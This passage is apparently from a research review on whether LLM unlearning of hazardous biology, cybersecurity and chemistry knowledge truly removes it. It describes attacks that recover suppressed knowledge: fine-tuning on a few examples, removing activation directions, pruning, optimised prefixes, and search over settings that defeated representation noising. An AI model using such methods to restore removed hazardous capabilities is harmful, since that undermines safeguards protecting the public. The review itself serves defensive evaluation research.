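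Part of this recovery probably came from restoring Zephyr's general language ability. LLMU had severely damaged its ability to predict ordinary web text, and this training improves that ability. A model that can write sentences again will answer more questions, but it can only answer them correctly if it still has the knowledge.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) at first seems to conflict with this. In models unlearned with relatives of RMU, training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but training on a few examples from the forget set or related text restored it fully. The amount of training may explain the conflict, since Doshi and Stickland's models were trained on a good deal of web text. *Beyond Forgetting* also reports that training on either WMDP subject restored the other, so cybersecurity text brought back biology knowledge that it is unlikely to have taught.

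### Does the subject of the training text matter?

*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that relearning works better with text closer to the forget set. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise finds that training within the forgotten subject undoes more unlearning than training outside it. This could mean that fine-tuning teaches the knowledge again, because closer text is more likely to contain the answers. But closer text also triggers the suppression more strongly, so training on it may instead be a more direct way to undo the suppression.

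Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the advantage of closely related text is largely an artefact of unequal training. The *BLUR* training sets differ in size, and one pass through a larger set involves more training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same amount of training and recorded the best result reached during it, most of the advantage disappeared. On one benchmark, where the model had to forget facts about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text brought back about as much as descriptions of the character did.

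They propose that the form of the training sentences matters more than their subject. To test this, they made a model forget 10 of the 200 invented authors in TOFU and focused on questions asking for an author's full name. They then trained the model either on other facts about the forgotten authors or on full-name questions about authors it was supposed to remember. Training on the full-name questions brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested. In one case with gradient ascent, training on the other facts recovered none of the names, while training on the full-name questions worked after a few steps.

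One author's name gives no clue to another's, so fine-tuning cannot have taught the model the names it recovered. Yoon and colleagues explain the result by dividing each answer into its stock phrasing ("the full name of the author is") and the name itself. During unlearning, the model's prediction error rose much more on the phrasing than on the name. Fine-tuning on other answers with the same phrasing repaired the phrasing, and the model could then complete the sentence with the name it still had. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, the errors on phrasing and name rose about equally, and fine-tuning did not recover the names.

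TOFU answers are unusually repetitive, so this mechanism is probably weaker for a forget set of research papers. It would still be a problem for a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model and screens their training data by topic, because harmless text on another topic would pass the screen. Repeating the unlearning after the customer fine-tunes the model, as Li and colleagues proposed, would be a better safeguard than screening by topic.

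Some of the clearest evidence comes from tests where the model must write out the forgotten text, because it can't do that by luck, as it could when choosing among four answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the relearning data give no direct information about the test questions. In one of its experiments, described by Yoon and colleagues, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters.

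### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a list of independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one could not realistically guess the last. They randomly split the list into two parts, $T$ and $V$, and unlearn both. The attacker receives the unlearned weights and the facts in $T$, trains the model on $T$, and tests it on $V$. They call this attack retraining on $T$.

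If the unlearning run suppressed all the facts in the same way, undoing the suppression for $T$ should also undo it for $V$. If it removed them, the training should restore only $T$, because $T$ contains no information about $V$. The developer's aim is then to find the unlearning method

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \, \max_A \, \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(A_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\right].$$

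Here $\theta$ is the original model, $U_{T \cup V}$ is unlearning applied to all the facts, and $A_T$ is an attack that uses only $T$. The formula averages over random splits and scores each method by the attack that works best against it. Retraining on $T$ is only one such attack, so it can show that an unlearned model fails the mutual-information criterion, but not that the model meets it.

The split also allows much more training. With an ordinary forget set, an experimenter has to stop after a few examples, before the training teaches the model the test answers. Deeb and Roger used four datasets and could train on 628 facts and test on another 157.

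| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them | How the researchers kept $T$ and $V$ apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Each date is a separate fact |
| MMLU | General knowledge in ten broad categories | Pretraining | $T$ and $V$ come from different categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining | They removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill |
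| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | Fine-tuning by the researchers | They generated every year at random |

WMDP needed heavy filtering because some of its questions are near-copies of others, and many rely on the same information. Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They think most of the discarded questions would not have leaked answers from $T$ to $V$, but they preferred to remove too many questions rather than too few.

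Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The third method trained the model on a plain sentence for each incorrect option, so that false statements might overwrite the true one. For all three, they unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so the unlearning had to affect the fact itself and not just one format.

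Deeb and Roger compared unlearned versions of the models that had lost no more than 5% of their original accuracy on the retain set. Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forget set considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining on $T$ then brought accuracy on $V$ close to its original level on all three datasets of pretrained facts. The models recovered at least 88% of their accuracy by Deeb and Roger's measure.

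Unlearning can evidently ruin a model without removing the knowledge it targets. Deeb and Roger tested whether the 5% limit had kept the methods from removing more by allowing greater damage. On the Years dataset, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and retraining on $T$ still restored high accuracy on $V$. They also often recovered the facts when the loss had no retain term.

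*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar result for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. The unlearned versions scored 0% on the forget set, but training them on 10% or 30% of that set restored a substantial part of the rest.

### What does a recovery rate of 88% mean?

Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

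They also retrain the original model, so any benefit from practising multiple-choice questions appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The comparisons by Łucki and colleagues and by Doshi and Stickland lack this control.

The rate takes no account of guessing, however. Suppose the original model scores 64% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 56.3%. The recovery rate is $56.3/64$, or 88%. But a model that knew nothing would still get 25% of four-choice questions right, for a recovery rate of $25/64$, or 39%. Subtracting the chance level from both scores gives

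$$\frac{56.3 - 25}{64 - 25} = \frac{31.3}{39} \approx 80\%.$$

By this measure, the unlearned model has recovered four fifths of the knowledge the original showed beyond guessing. The correction is larger where the original model knew less. If the original scored 42%, as the models do on cybersecurity, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 37%. It would then have recovered 12 of the original's 17 points above guessing, or about 70%.

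These scores are illustrative, and the real ones are uncertain. Each real accuracy comes from two runs on 157 questions, and Deeb and Roger estimate a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. A difference like that between 88% and 95% therefore means little. Even the corrected figures imply that most of the knowledge was still in the weights. The rest may have been removed, or retraining may have failed to recover it.

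Final accuracy on held-out facts is a better measure than the number of points a model gained from retraining, because the gain depends on how far unlearning had lowered the score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which scores a defence with the same split, relies on final accuracy for this reason.

### Why facts added by fine-tuning behave differently

On Random Birthdays, the results depended on the unlearning method. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it stayed below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. The original model had just memorised these birthdays, so it presumably scored close to 100%, and a 35% recovery rate would mean an accuracy of about 35%. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. The models unlearned with gradient difference or wrong answers therefore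 did little better than a model with nothing to recover.

Retraining on $T$ might have failed because it cannot uncover birthdays even when the model still has them. Deeb and Roger ruled that out in a separate experiment that kept the facts in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the facts in the first half intact. The model's accuracy on the birthdays it was supposed to forget fell to 35%, although it still knew 82% of the others. Retraining on $T$ quickly raised the 35% to 83%. Retraining can therefore find hidden birthdays, at least in this artificial case, so its failure after ordinary gradient difference is fair evidence that few were left.

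Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easy to reverse. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) cites several earlier studies that found fine-tuning modifies a model's internal knowledge only slightly. A second explanation is that a fact from pretraining may have appeared in thousands of documents, in different words and alongside other facts, while an invented birthday appears in a handful of similar sentences and nothing else the model knows depends on it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) offers this explanation for models that handle both images and text, and found that unlearning erased invented identities and landmarks much faster than real faces and landmarks. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) compared invented people with celebrities in Llama 2 7B and also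 found the fine-tuned facts more vulnerable to unlearning.

Still, unlearning doesn't always remove fine-tuned facts. Yoon and colleagues recovered the names of TOFU authors, which their model had also learned through fine-tuning, and gradient ascent was one of the methods that had failed to remove them. Format may partly explain the difference. Yoon and colleagues retrained their model on questions in the same form as the forget set, whereas Deeb and Roger unlearned sentences and retrained on multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when the two formats match. But Deeb and Roger recovered pretrained facts despite the same mismatch.

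The Random Birthdays result is also rather fragile. An early version of the dataset accidentally listed a few names twice, with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the birthdays in that version. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find the mistake. After they fixed it, the result reversed for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They tested only one dataset of this kind and leave the general question open.

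Success at unlearning invented facts on a benchmark may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. NPO's best results came from TOFU, where the model learned every fact by fine-tuning. But a commercial model learns its virology in pretraining, and retraining on T recovered the most when the knowledge came from pretraining.

### What a control model must show

Relearning is evidence of hidden knowledge only if a model that never had the knowledge would improve less from the same training. Feng and colleagues showed that this condition can fail. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU authors were invented, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about them and tested it on other questions from the set. Its accuracy rose significantly, even though its original training data could not have included these authors. An experimenter who saw the same rise in an unlearned model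 might have concluded that the facts had survived unlearning.

Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the questions. A model might learn, for example, which kinds of answer tend to be correct for an invented author, without learning anything about a particular one. This is a good objection to any test that reports a gain without a control. It is less damaging to the result from Łucki and colleagues, where ten examples returned a model almost to its original score on questions written by experts. (Feng and colleagues mistakenly describe the 62.4% for RMU as the result of training on five retain-set examples. Those five came from the forget set, and the retain-set figure is the 61.6% from ten.)

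They raise a similar objection to the optimised prefix that Łucki and colleagues placed before each question. Specifying the right answer to 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions takes roughly $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits, and the prefix has room for about 1,500, so it could in principle contain the answers. But this doesn't show that it does, and the search for the prefix used only six of the questions. Feng and colleagues raised a small model's score from 39.9% to 53.8% with a prefix, but they had optimised it on a copy of the model that had memorised the test. Fine-tuning can change millions of weights and has far more room than any prefix, so whether it could have taught the model the answers depends on whether the training data contained them.

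A useful control is a model that never learned the hazardous knowledge but otherwise matches the unlearned model, with similar general ability and knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Both models must receive the same further training and the same test. If the control improves as fast as the unlearned model, the training taught both of them. If the control improves much more slowly or not at all, the unlearned model must have retained some of the knowledge in its weights.

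Deeb and Roger's model that had never seen the birthdays meets these conditions well. Its score of 31.2% is slightly above chance, but it is the best of many attempts on a small test, so it suggests very little leakage from $T$ to $V$. They could not run this control on the other three datasets because Llama 3 had already learned those facts in pretraining. For pretrained facts, the interpretation of the 88% therefore depends on their argument that the facts are independent. This argument is convincing for dates of unrelated events but a little weaker for WMDP, where they relied on automatic filtering and a manual check of the closest remaining pairs.

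Retraining a modern language model without the forget set takes too much computing to be feasible, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), but it is possible with small models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. One learned from all the articles and then unlearned biology through RMU. The training data for a second model excluded the articles classed as biology, and the data for a third also excluded those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The researchers then trained each model on biology text until it predicted such text as well as a normally trained model does.

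| Model | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then unlearned with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Never saw the biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Never saw biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million tokens |

This training taught all three models biology, but the RMU model needed only about a seventh as much text as the controls. Most of this advantage must have come from biology it had not lost, because knowledge of neighbouring subjects gave only a small head start. The control that had read about medicine and chemistry caught up only 7 million tokens sooner than the one that had not, whereas the RMU model was 72 million tokens ahead of it.

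These models are tiny by current standards, and they were tested on predicting text, not answering questions. The classifier that sorted the articles will also have missed some biology, which would have given the controls a head start and made the gap look smaller than it is. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model had the same kind of head start when it relearned Korean.

Slow relearning is harder to interpret than fast relearning. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image-generating models with a model retrained without the forgotten class of image. On a dataset of handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model after both had the same brief training. These results come from single runs, and results on other datasets were quite different. A model that relearns more slowly than one that never knew the material is not equivalent to it. Something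 in its weights must be slowing the new training, and that can happen whether or not the old knowledge is still there.

Some defences, such as representation noising, are meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tested a model supplied by the method's developers and searched more widely than usual for training settings that worked. With the best settings, the model reached the same accuracy on $V$ as the original model did after retraining. Someone who had tried only a few settings could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

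## Do biological, chemical and cyber knowledge survive unlearning differently?

Biological and cybersecurity knowledge both survive RMU, and attacks have recovered similar shares of each. The evidence for biology is much stronger because language models start further above chance on the biology questions, which leaves more accuracy for unlearning to remove and attacks to recover. There is very little evidence on chemistry.

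### What RMU did to each subject

Li and colleagues applied the final version of RMU to three open models from around 2023. They unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, alternating between the two during training, and did not unlearn chemistry. The table gives accuracy on each part of WMDP before and after unlearning.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry (not unlearned) |
|---|---|---|---|
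| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 45.8% → 45.8% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 58.6% → 55.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 55.2% → 54.7% |

The biology scores fell by about twice as many points as the cybersecurity scores, but they also had about twice as far to fall. It is fairer to compare the share of its above-chance accuracy that each model lost:

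$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - 25}.$$

For Zephyr-7B, this is $32.5/38.7$, or 84%, on biology and $15.8/19.0$, or 83%, on cybersecurity. The figures are 89% and 84% for Yi-34B, and 82% and 79% for Mixtral. By this measure, RMU suppressed the two subjects about equally well.

Even GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, scored only 55.3% on cybersecurity when Li's team tested it for comparison, against 82.2% on biology and 64.7% on chemistry. A newer model that scored 80% on cybersecurity before unlearning would make it much easier to measure how much of that knowledge unlearning suppressed and how much an attack recovered.

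Biology is also the only subject with a private set of questions, 122 that Li and colleagues did not publish. Scores on these stayed close to the public scores before and after unlearning, so training on published papers also suppressed knowledge that experts did not want to ask about in public. With so few questions, each private score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a moderate difference could go undetected. There are also no private scores from after an attack. An attack that restores the public score would probably restore the private one too, since the two had moved together until then, but that is an inference.

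Li and colleagues left chemistry out because they were unsure whether the benefit of unlearning it would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. That harm might be large, because 127 of the chemistry test's 408 questions cover what they call general knowledge, meaning the basic science of the materials and their properties. A model that lost this knowledge would presumably get worse at ordinary chemistry.

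Chemistry scores hardly changed when the models unlearned biological and cyber knowledge. Yi-34B's score fell by 3.2 points, or about 13 questions, which could be chance. RMU can at least disrupt biology without disrupting chemistry.

### Attacks on cybersecurity knowledge

Łucki and colleagues repeated their attacks to recover cybersecurity knowledge. They put these results in an appendix because the gap between the original and unlearned models was smaller, which made the results more volatile. They reused the RMU model, which had unlearned both subjects, but trained new NPO and DPO models on cybersecurity. The unprotected Zephyr-7B scored 42.6%. The last two columns show how much of the accuracy lost through RMU each attack recovered.

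| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO | RMU loss recovered, cybersecurity | RMU loss recovered, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27.7% | 32.7% | 33.5% | – | – |
| Reading the intermediate layers | 30.0% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 15% | 6% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 41.6% | 35.0% | 36.9% | 93% | 101% |
| Pruning | 41.8% | 33.1% | 33.6% | 95% | 70% |
| Adding an optimised prefix | 35.3% | 37.0% | 36.7% | 51% | 70% |
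| Training on five forget-set examples | 41.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 94% | 94% |

Three different attacks each recovered more than 90% of the cybersecurity accuracy that RMU had removed. Arditi and Chughtai's earlier attack had recovered a smaller share of the lost accuracy on cybersecurity than on biology. The later results suggest that this was because their attack was less effective at recovering cybersecurity knowledge, rather than because RMU had removed more of it.

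The differences between the last two columns deserve little weight. Pruning recovered 95% of the loss on cybersecurity and 70% on biology, but the gap between those percentages is equivalent to less than four points of cybersecurity score. Each cybersecurity score has a margin of error of about two points from the choice of questions alone.

Li and colleagues had already restored a model's cybersecurity score through further training. They applied an early version of their unlearning method to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, then trained it on the cybersecurity forget set until its loss stopped changing. The model could have relearned the material from that much text, but relearning it from five examples is far less likely.

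Doshi and Stickland's results are consistent with this, since training on general web text brought scores in both subjects back to within about two points of the originals. Rewording the questions recovered little cybersecurity knowledge, except from one Llama model unlearned with LLMU.

### Why the cybersecurity results are hard to read

NPO and DPO removed about nine tenths of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on biology but only a little over half on cybersecurity. An attack therefore had only nine or ten percentage points to recover on cybersecurity, compared with about 35 on biology. A two-point error matters little for biology, but it is about a fifth of the accuracy lost on cybersecurity.

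The forget set may be part of the reason. The cybersecurity texts are mostly pages scraped from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Łucki and colleagues say these are often of doubtful quality. They trained the NPO and DPO models on questions that a language model wrote from these texts, so poor texts would have produced poor training examples. RMU worked better with the same collection, perhaps because an RMU model only has to learn to recognize text on the topic.

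One result depended heavily on the format of the questions. When Łucki and colleagues removed directions from every layer of the NPO model, it scored 23.4% on cybersecurity and 25.6% on MMLU, both about what guessing would give, because the attack had badly damaged the model's general abilities. With the questions in chat format, the same kind of attack gave 34.1% on cybersecurity and left MMLU at 55.0%. Someone who had run only the first test might have taken the low cybersecurity score as evidence that the knowledge was gone. The 35.0% in the table comes from a version of the attack that removes a direction at only one layer.

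A model may score low on cybersecurity even if it was not trained to unlearn it. Łucki and colleagues tested each of their NPO and DPO models on the subjects it had not been trained to unlearn.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, trained on biology | 29.7% | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| NPO, trained on cybersecurity | 62.0% | 32.2% | 41.1% |
| DPO, trained on biology | 27.6% | 33.5% | 28.6% |
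| DPO, trained on cybersecurity | 57.0% | 33.7% | 41.6% |

The DPO model trained to refuse biology questions did as badly on cybersecurity as the one trained to refuse cybersecurity questions. With NPO, training on biology lowered cybersecurity accuracy by more than half as much as training on cybersecurity did. Training on cybersecurity affected biology much less, and both cybersecurity models kept most of their biology accuracy. General damage probably explains some of this, because the biology models also lost more accuracy on MMLU. Whatever the cause, a ten-point drop on the cybersecurity questions is poor evidence that a method has specifically targeted cybersecurity knowledge.

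### Chemistry

Łucki and colleagues, Doshi and Stickland, Deeb and Roger, and Che and colleagues ran the main recovery experiments, which tested hazardous knowledge in biology and, in some cases, cybersecurity. None of the experiments tested whether chemistry knowledge could be recovered after unlearning.

The chemistry column above is the closest we have to evidence, and it concerns spillover from unlearning biology. The original Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% when Li and colleagues tested it. The DPO model, which was trained to unlearn biology but not chemistry, scored 28.6%, close to guessing. Sampling error on 408 questions could explain four or five points of that drop, but not all 17. The model may have refused chemistry questions because they resemble biology questions. Its chemistry knowledge is very likely intact, but Łucki and colleagues did not report a chemistry score after any of their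 attacks.

Models learn chemistry in pretraining, as they do biology, so the same unlearning methods would probably hide chemical knowledge rather than remove it. Unlearning chemistry could still reduce a model's general ability by a different amount than unlearning biology does, and concern about that loss was the original reason for not attempting it.

### Facts and skills

A model that has truly lost an isolated fact, such as the year an organisation was founded, cannot work it out again, but it may be able to rebuild a lost skill from its other abilities. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, requires understanding the programming language, following the logic and noticing where the program does something its writer did not intend. The model needs these same abilities to help with ordinary programming.

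WMDP's biology questions mostly test knowledge, although Li and colleagues say that some of it is practical, such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory experiment. The cybersecurity questions are more mixed. Li and colleagues categorize 881 of the 1,987 as questions about low-level machine instructions, a piece of a program or recorded network traffic, which take some skill in reading code or data to answer. Another 454 cover breaking into a system and what an attacker does afterwards, and many of these are closer to tests of fact because they concern widely used tools.

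Even the questions about code only require the model to choose one of four answers about a short extract. They don't test whether it can search a large program for a flaw, or write code, run it and fix it when it fails. A model could lose accuracy on the test and keep most of these abilities, or the reverse.

After RMU, Yi-34B scored almost at chance on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but its score on MMLU's college computer science questions fell only from 63% to 57%. If RMU had removed the general ability to reason about programs, the second score should have fallen further. More likely, the model still has that ability but can't use it when a question looks like hacking. However, the published scores are totals, so they don't show how well Yi-34B could read the code in WMDP before unlearning.

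*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which covers research up to mid-2026, treats unlearning as a way to secure a deployed model against people who would extract private data, copyrighted text or dangerous information. It classes cyberattack techniques as one kind of "harmful factual association", in the same category as biological agents and chemical synthesis. The benchmarks it identifies as the basis of current evaluation, including TOFU and WMDP, mainly test whether a model can recall facts or reproduce text, so they provide little evidence of whether an unlearned model can still carry out a security task.

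The survey distinguishes three depths of unlearning: suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting. According to the survey, suppression is enough for copyrighted text in ordinary conditions, but true forgetting is the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, and none of the reviewed methods reliably achieves it.

The survey defines true forgetting as equivalence to a retrained model. This standard works reasonably well for facts, but a model could meet it and still have a hazardous skill. A model retrained without any text about hacking would still have been trained on a vast amount of ordinary code and discussion of bugs. Some bugs are security flaws, so it could probably find a few. A retrained model would have much more trouble guessing the result of a virology experiment that was missing from its training data.

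A recovered skill is weaker evidence of failed unlearning than a recovered fact, because a model that never saw the forget set might have the skill too. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test skills from their version of WMDP for much the same reason. Evidence that unlearning hides knowledge is therefore strongest for facts and least clear for the part of cybersecurity where language models may be most useful to an attacker.

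### Overlap with legitimate study

Unlearning also damages a model's knowledge of the ordinary subjects around each hazard to different degrees. Li and colleagues measured this with four MMLU subjects, two closely related to the hazardous material and two less closely related.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
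| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Computer security | 65% → 45% | 84% → 46% | 80% → 58% |
| College computer science | 50% → 49% | 63% → 57% | 64% → 67% |

Virology accuracy fell to chance in two of the three models, and the third lost nearly two thirds of its above-chance accuracy. In computer security, the models lost between 40% and 64% of their above-chance accuracy. Scores in the broader college subjects changed by at most six points, and Mixtral's small gain in computer science is presumably noise. So RMU spares most of biology and computing but damages the subjects closest to the hazard, where a student or professional would most often need the model's help.

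Unlearning probably harms virology more because so much of the hazardous biology concerns viruses. Dual-use virology, viral vectors and enhanced pandemic pathogens make up 689 of the 1,273 biology questions, and the forget set consists of the papers those questions were based on.

A smaller loss of knowledge about computer security could still do more harm in practice. Li and colleagues accept some loss of knowledge about viral vectors, which researchers use in gene therapy, because they think the general public gains little from access to it. That argument is harder to make for cybersecurity, because many people defend ordinary systems and need to know how attacks work. Li and colleagues tried to limit the problem by writing mostly questions about offence, but they acknowledge that unlearning this material may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

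To protect neighbouring knowledge, Li and colleagues collected a retain set from each subject's own field, with papers on general biology and texts on topics such as programming and databases, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles. They explain that a retain set too similar to the forget set can teach the model the unlearned knowledge again. This fits the relearning attack by Łucki and colleagues, in which ten of the general biology papers almost fully restored the RMU model's hazardous biology score.

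## Does a recovered test score amount to a dangerous capability?

WMDP counts an answer as correct whenever the right letter is the most probable one, however small its lead. A model that assigns 28% to the right letter and 24% to each of the other three gets the same credit as a model that assigns 100% to the right letter.

The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier, because an expert has decided what is worth asking and listed the right answer with three wrong ones. A correct choice therefore adds at most two bits of information ($\log_2 4 = 2$). Someone who wanted to misuse a model would have no such list and would have to know what to ask. The model would have to write out an answer, explain how to apply it and work out what had gone wrong if it failed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) make a similar point that the biology questions test factual knowledge,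 while actual help with a biological threat may also require reasoning about images and using tools.

### Right letters and broken prose

Łucki and colleagues found that an attack can restore a model's test accuracy without restoring its ability to write a useful answer. They tested 24 optimised prefixes that had recovered different amounts of accuracy from the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, putting each one before the biology questions and letting the model write 50 tokens. They then measured the original model's perplexity on that text, which is low when the text resembles the original's own writing.

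Among prefixes that scored below 40%, the more accurate ones tended to produce more fluent text. Above that level, this pattern no longer held. The most accurate prefixes did not produce the most fluent text, and those that did varied widely in accuracy. It was fairly easy to find a prefix that made the model reply coherently and plausibly, but the replies were often wrong and overconfident.

Someone who judged the attacks by reading the replies would therefore count a confident, wrong answer as a success, and would count gibberish as a failure even when the model's letter probabilities showed that it had recovered most of its biology knowledge. Łucki and colleagues draw this lesson for jailbreak research generally, where an automated judge or a keyword search often decides whether an attack worked.

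Their experiment with altered questions gives an idea of the size of the gap. At one setting, the alterations brought the RMU model within 2.2 points of the original's accuracy. The researchers also had the original model write answers to the plain questions, and measured the RMU model's perplexity on those answers, which is higher the less likely the model is to write them. After a plain question, the perplexity was about 2,370, or 1,600 times the original model's own. After the altered question it was 31, still about 20 times the original's. So the RMU model chose letters almost as well as the original but remained much less likely to write what the original would have written. Part of that factor of 20 must come from the alterations themselves, since a normally worded answer is a less natural continuation of an oddly written question.

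### How many recovered answers are genuine?

The 2026 forum study of Llama 3 8B, which removed directions from the activations of unlearned models, also examined the models' written replies. It used six publicly available versions of the model, unlearned with gradient difference, NPO, RMU, variants of NPO and RMU, and IDK-AP. For questions where the model's choice changed after an attack, the study sorted the replies into three groups. In a genuine recovery, the reasoning supported the correct answer. In a format artifact, the model picked the right option but its text did not support it. The remaining replies contradicted the chosen option or made no sense.

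The published ratings cover only two of the six methods.

| Answers rated | Genuine | Format artifact | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct after the attack | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct before and after | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU variant, newly correct after the attack | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU variant, correct before and after | 60% | 10% | 30% |

For comparison, about 6.7% of the original model's answers were contradictory. The rows for answers that were correct all along are a useful control because they show that much of the bad reasoning comes from the unlearned model, regardless of which answers the attack recovered.

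Lucky guesses explain some of the rest. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the others, so that its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. The attacked RMU model scored 53.9%, which means it would know about 38.5% of the answers and guess another 15.4% correctly. About 29% of its correct answers would then be guesses, which shouldn't be expected to come with sound reasoning. The 40% figure is therefore better compared with the remaining 71% than with 100%.

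The study doesn't state its sample sizes, but every percentage in the table fits a sample of 30. If that is right, each figure has a margin of error of about 18 points, and the difference between 40% and 63% could be chance. A second, smaller reading after further training found a similar pattern, though the rater was not blinded. All six models descend from Llama 3 8B, and judging whether reasoning is sound is partly subjective. The result is good evidence that accuracy overstates how much usable explanation is recovered, but it would be a mistake to multiply other papers' recovery scores by 0.4.

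The study's incoherent NPO model is a more extreme case. Its score of 56.4% makes it look like the second most successful recovery, after the RMU variant's 57.9%, but an attacker who asked it for an explanation would get nothing useful.

### Answering without the question

A model can also do well on WMDP without knowing much biology. If a question about a machine had the options "it stops", "it speeds up", "nothing happens" and "it runs slowly until the belt has warmed up, and then normally", someone who hadn't seen the question might well choose the last one, because question writers tend to qualify a true answer to make it hard to dispute. Other options can be ruled out because they are absurd or contradict basic biology.

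O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They also showed three large language models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice what guessing would give. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if each had guessed at random.

The researchers built two stricter tests. The first drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The second gives the model each question without the options. The researchers then calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. Because the options never appear together, the model can't compare them or eliminate any. This test has 1,076 questions because 197 of the originals make no sense without a list of options (for instance,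 those with "both A and C" as an answer).

These tests compared two models of 6.9 billion parameters, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove text about biological threats.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model with filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% |
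| Fill-in version | 36.3% | 24.4% |

The second model had read very little of the relevant material, yet it scored 15 points above chance on the full test, though no better than guessing on the fill-in version. The usual 25% is therefore too low a baseline for a model that reads well. Some of the remaining 9.7 points on the 868 questions may come from knowledge that slipped through the filter, but shortcuts probably account for a good part, because removing the questions that three models can all guess doesn't remove every clue.

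The fill-in test is imperfect too. The ordinary model scored only 36.3% on it, so scores with and without the knowledge are close together, and a small recovery would be hard to detect. The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on how the answer is phrased.

### What shortcuts do to the recovery scores

An unlearned model that scores 29% is not using these shortcuts, or it would score higher. RMU scrambles the model's whole representation of a hazardous question, including the answer options, which would keep it from eliminating any of them. An attack that undoes the scrambling restores the model's ability to reason about the options, along with access to whatever biology it knows. Some of the recovered points could therefore come from elimination.

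Test-taking shortcuts matter most when interpreting the NPO results. In the main comparison by Łucki and colleagues, their NPO model scored between 38.6% and 47.4% after the attacks. Always choosing the longest answer would score about as much, so those results alone can't establish that the model recovered its biology knowledge. The RMU model's scores of 62% to 65% are stronger evidence of recovery because they are well above what even much larger models achieved without seeing the questions. The NPO model also recovered fully after more extensive training, so it had presumably kept its knowledge too.

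An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that an attack can raise a test score without recovering much knowledge. They used a small set of questions to find a change to their filtered models' activations that made the models answer correctly. The attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but failed on the fill-in test. Those models had little knowledge to recover, and the researchers suspect that the attack had found general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Ordinary practice with the format is less of a concern, because training both kinds of model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice items from other subjects raised scores on the 868 questions by only about two points.

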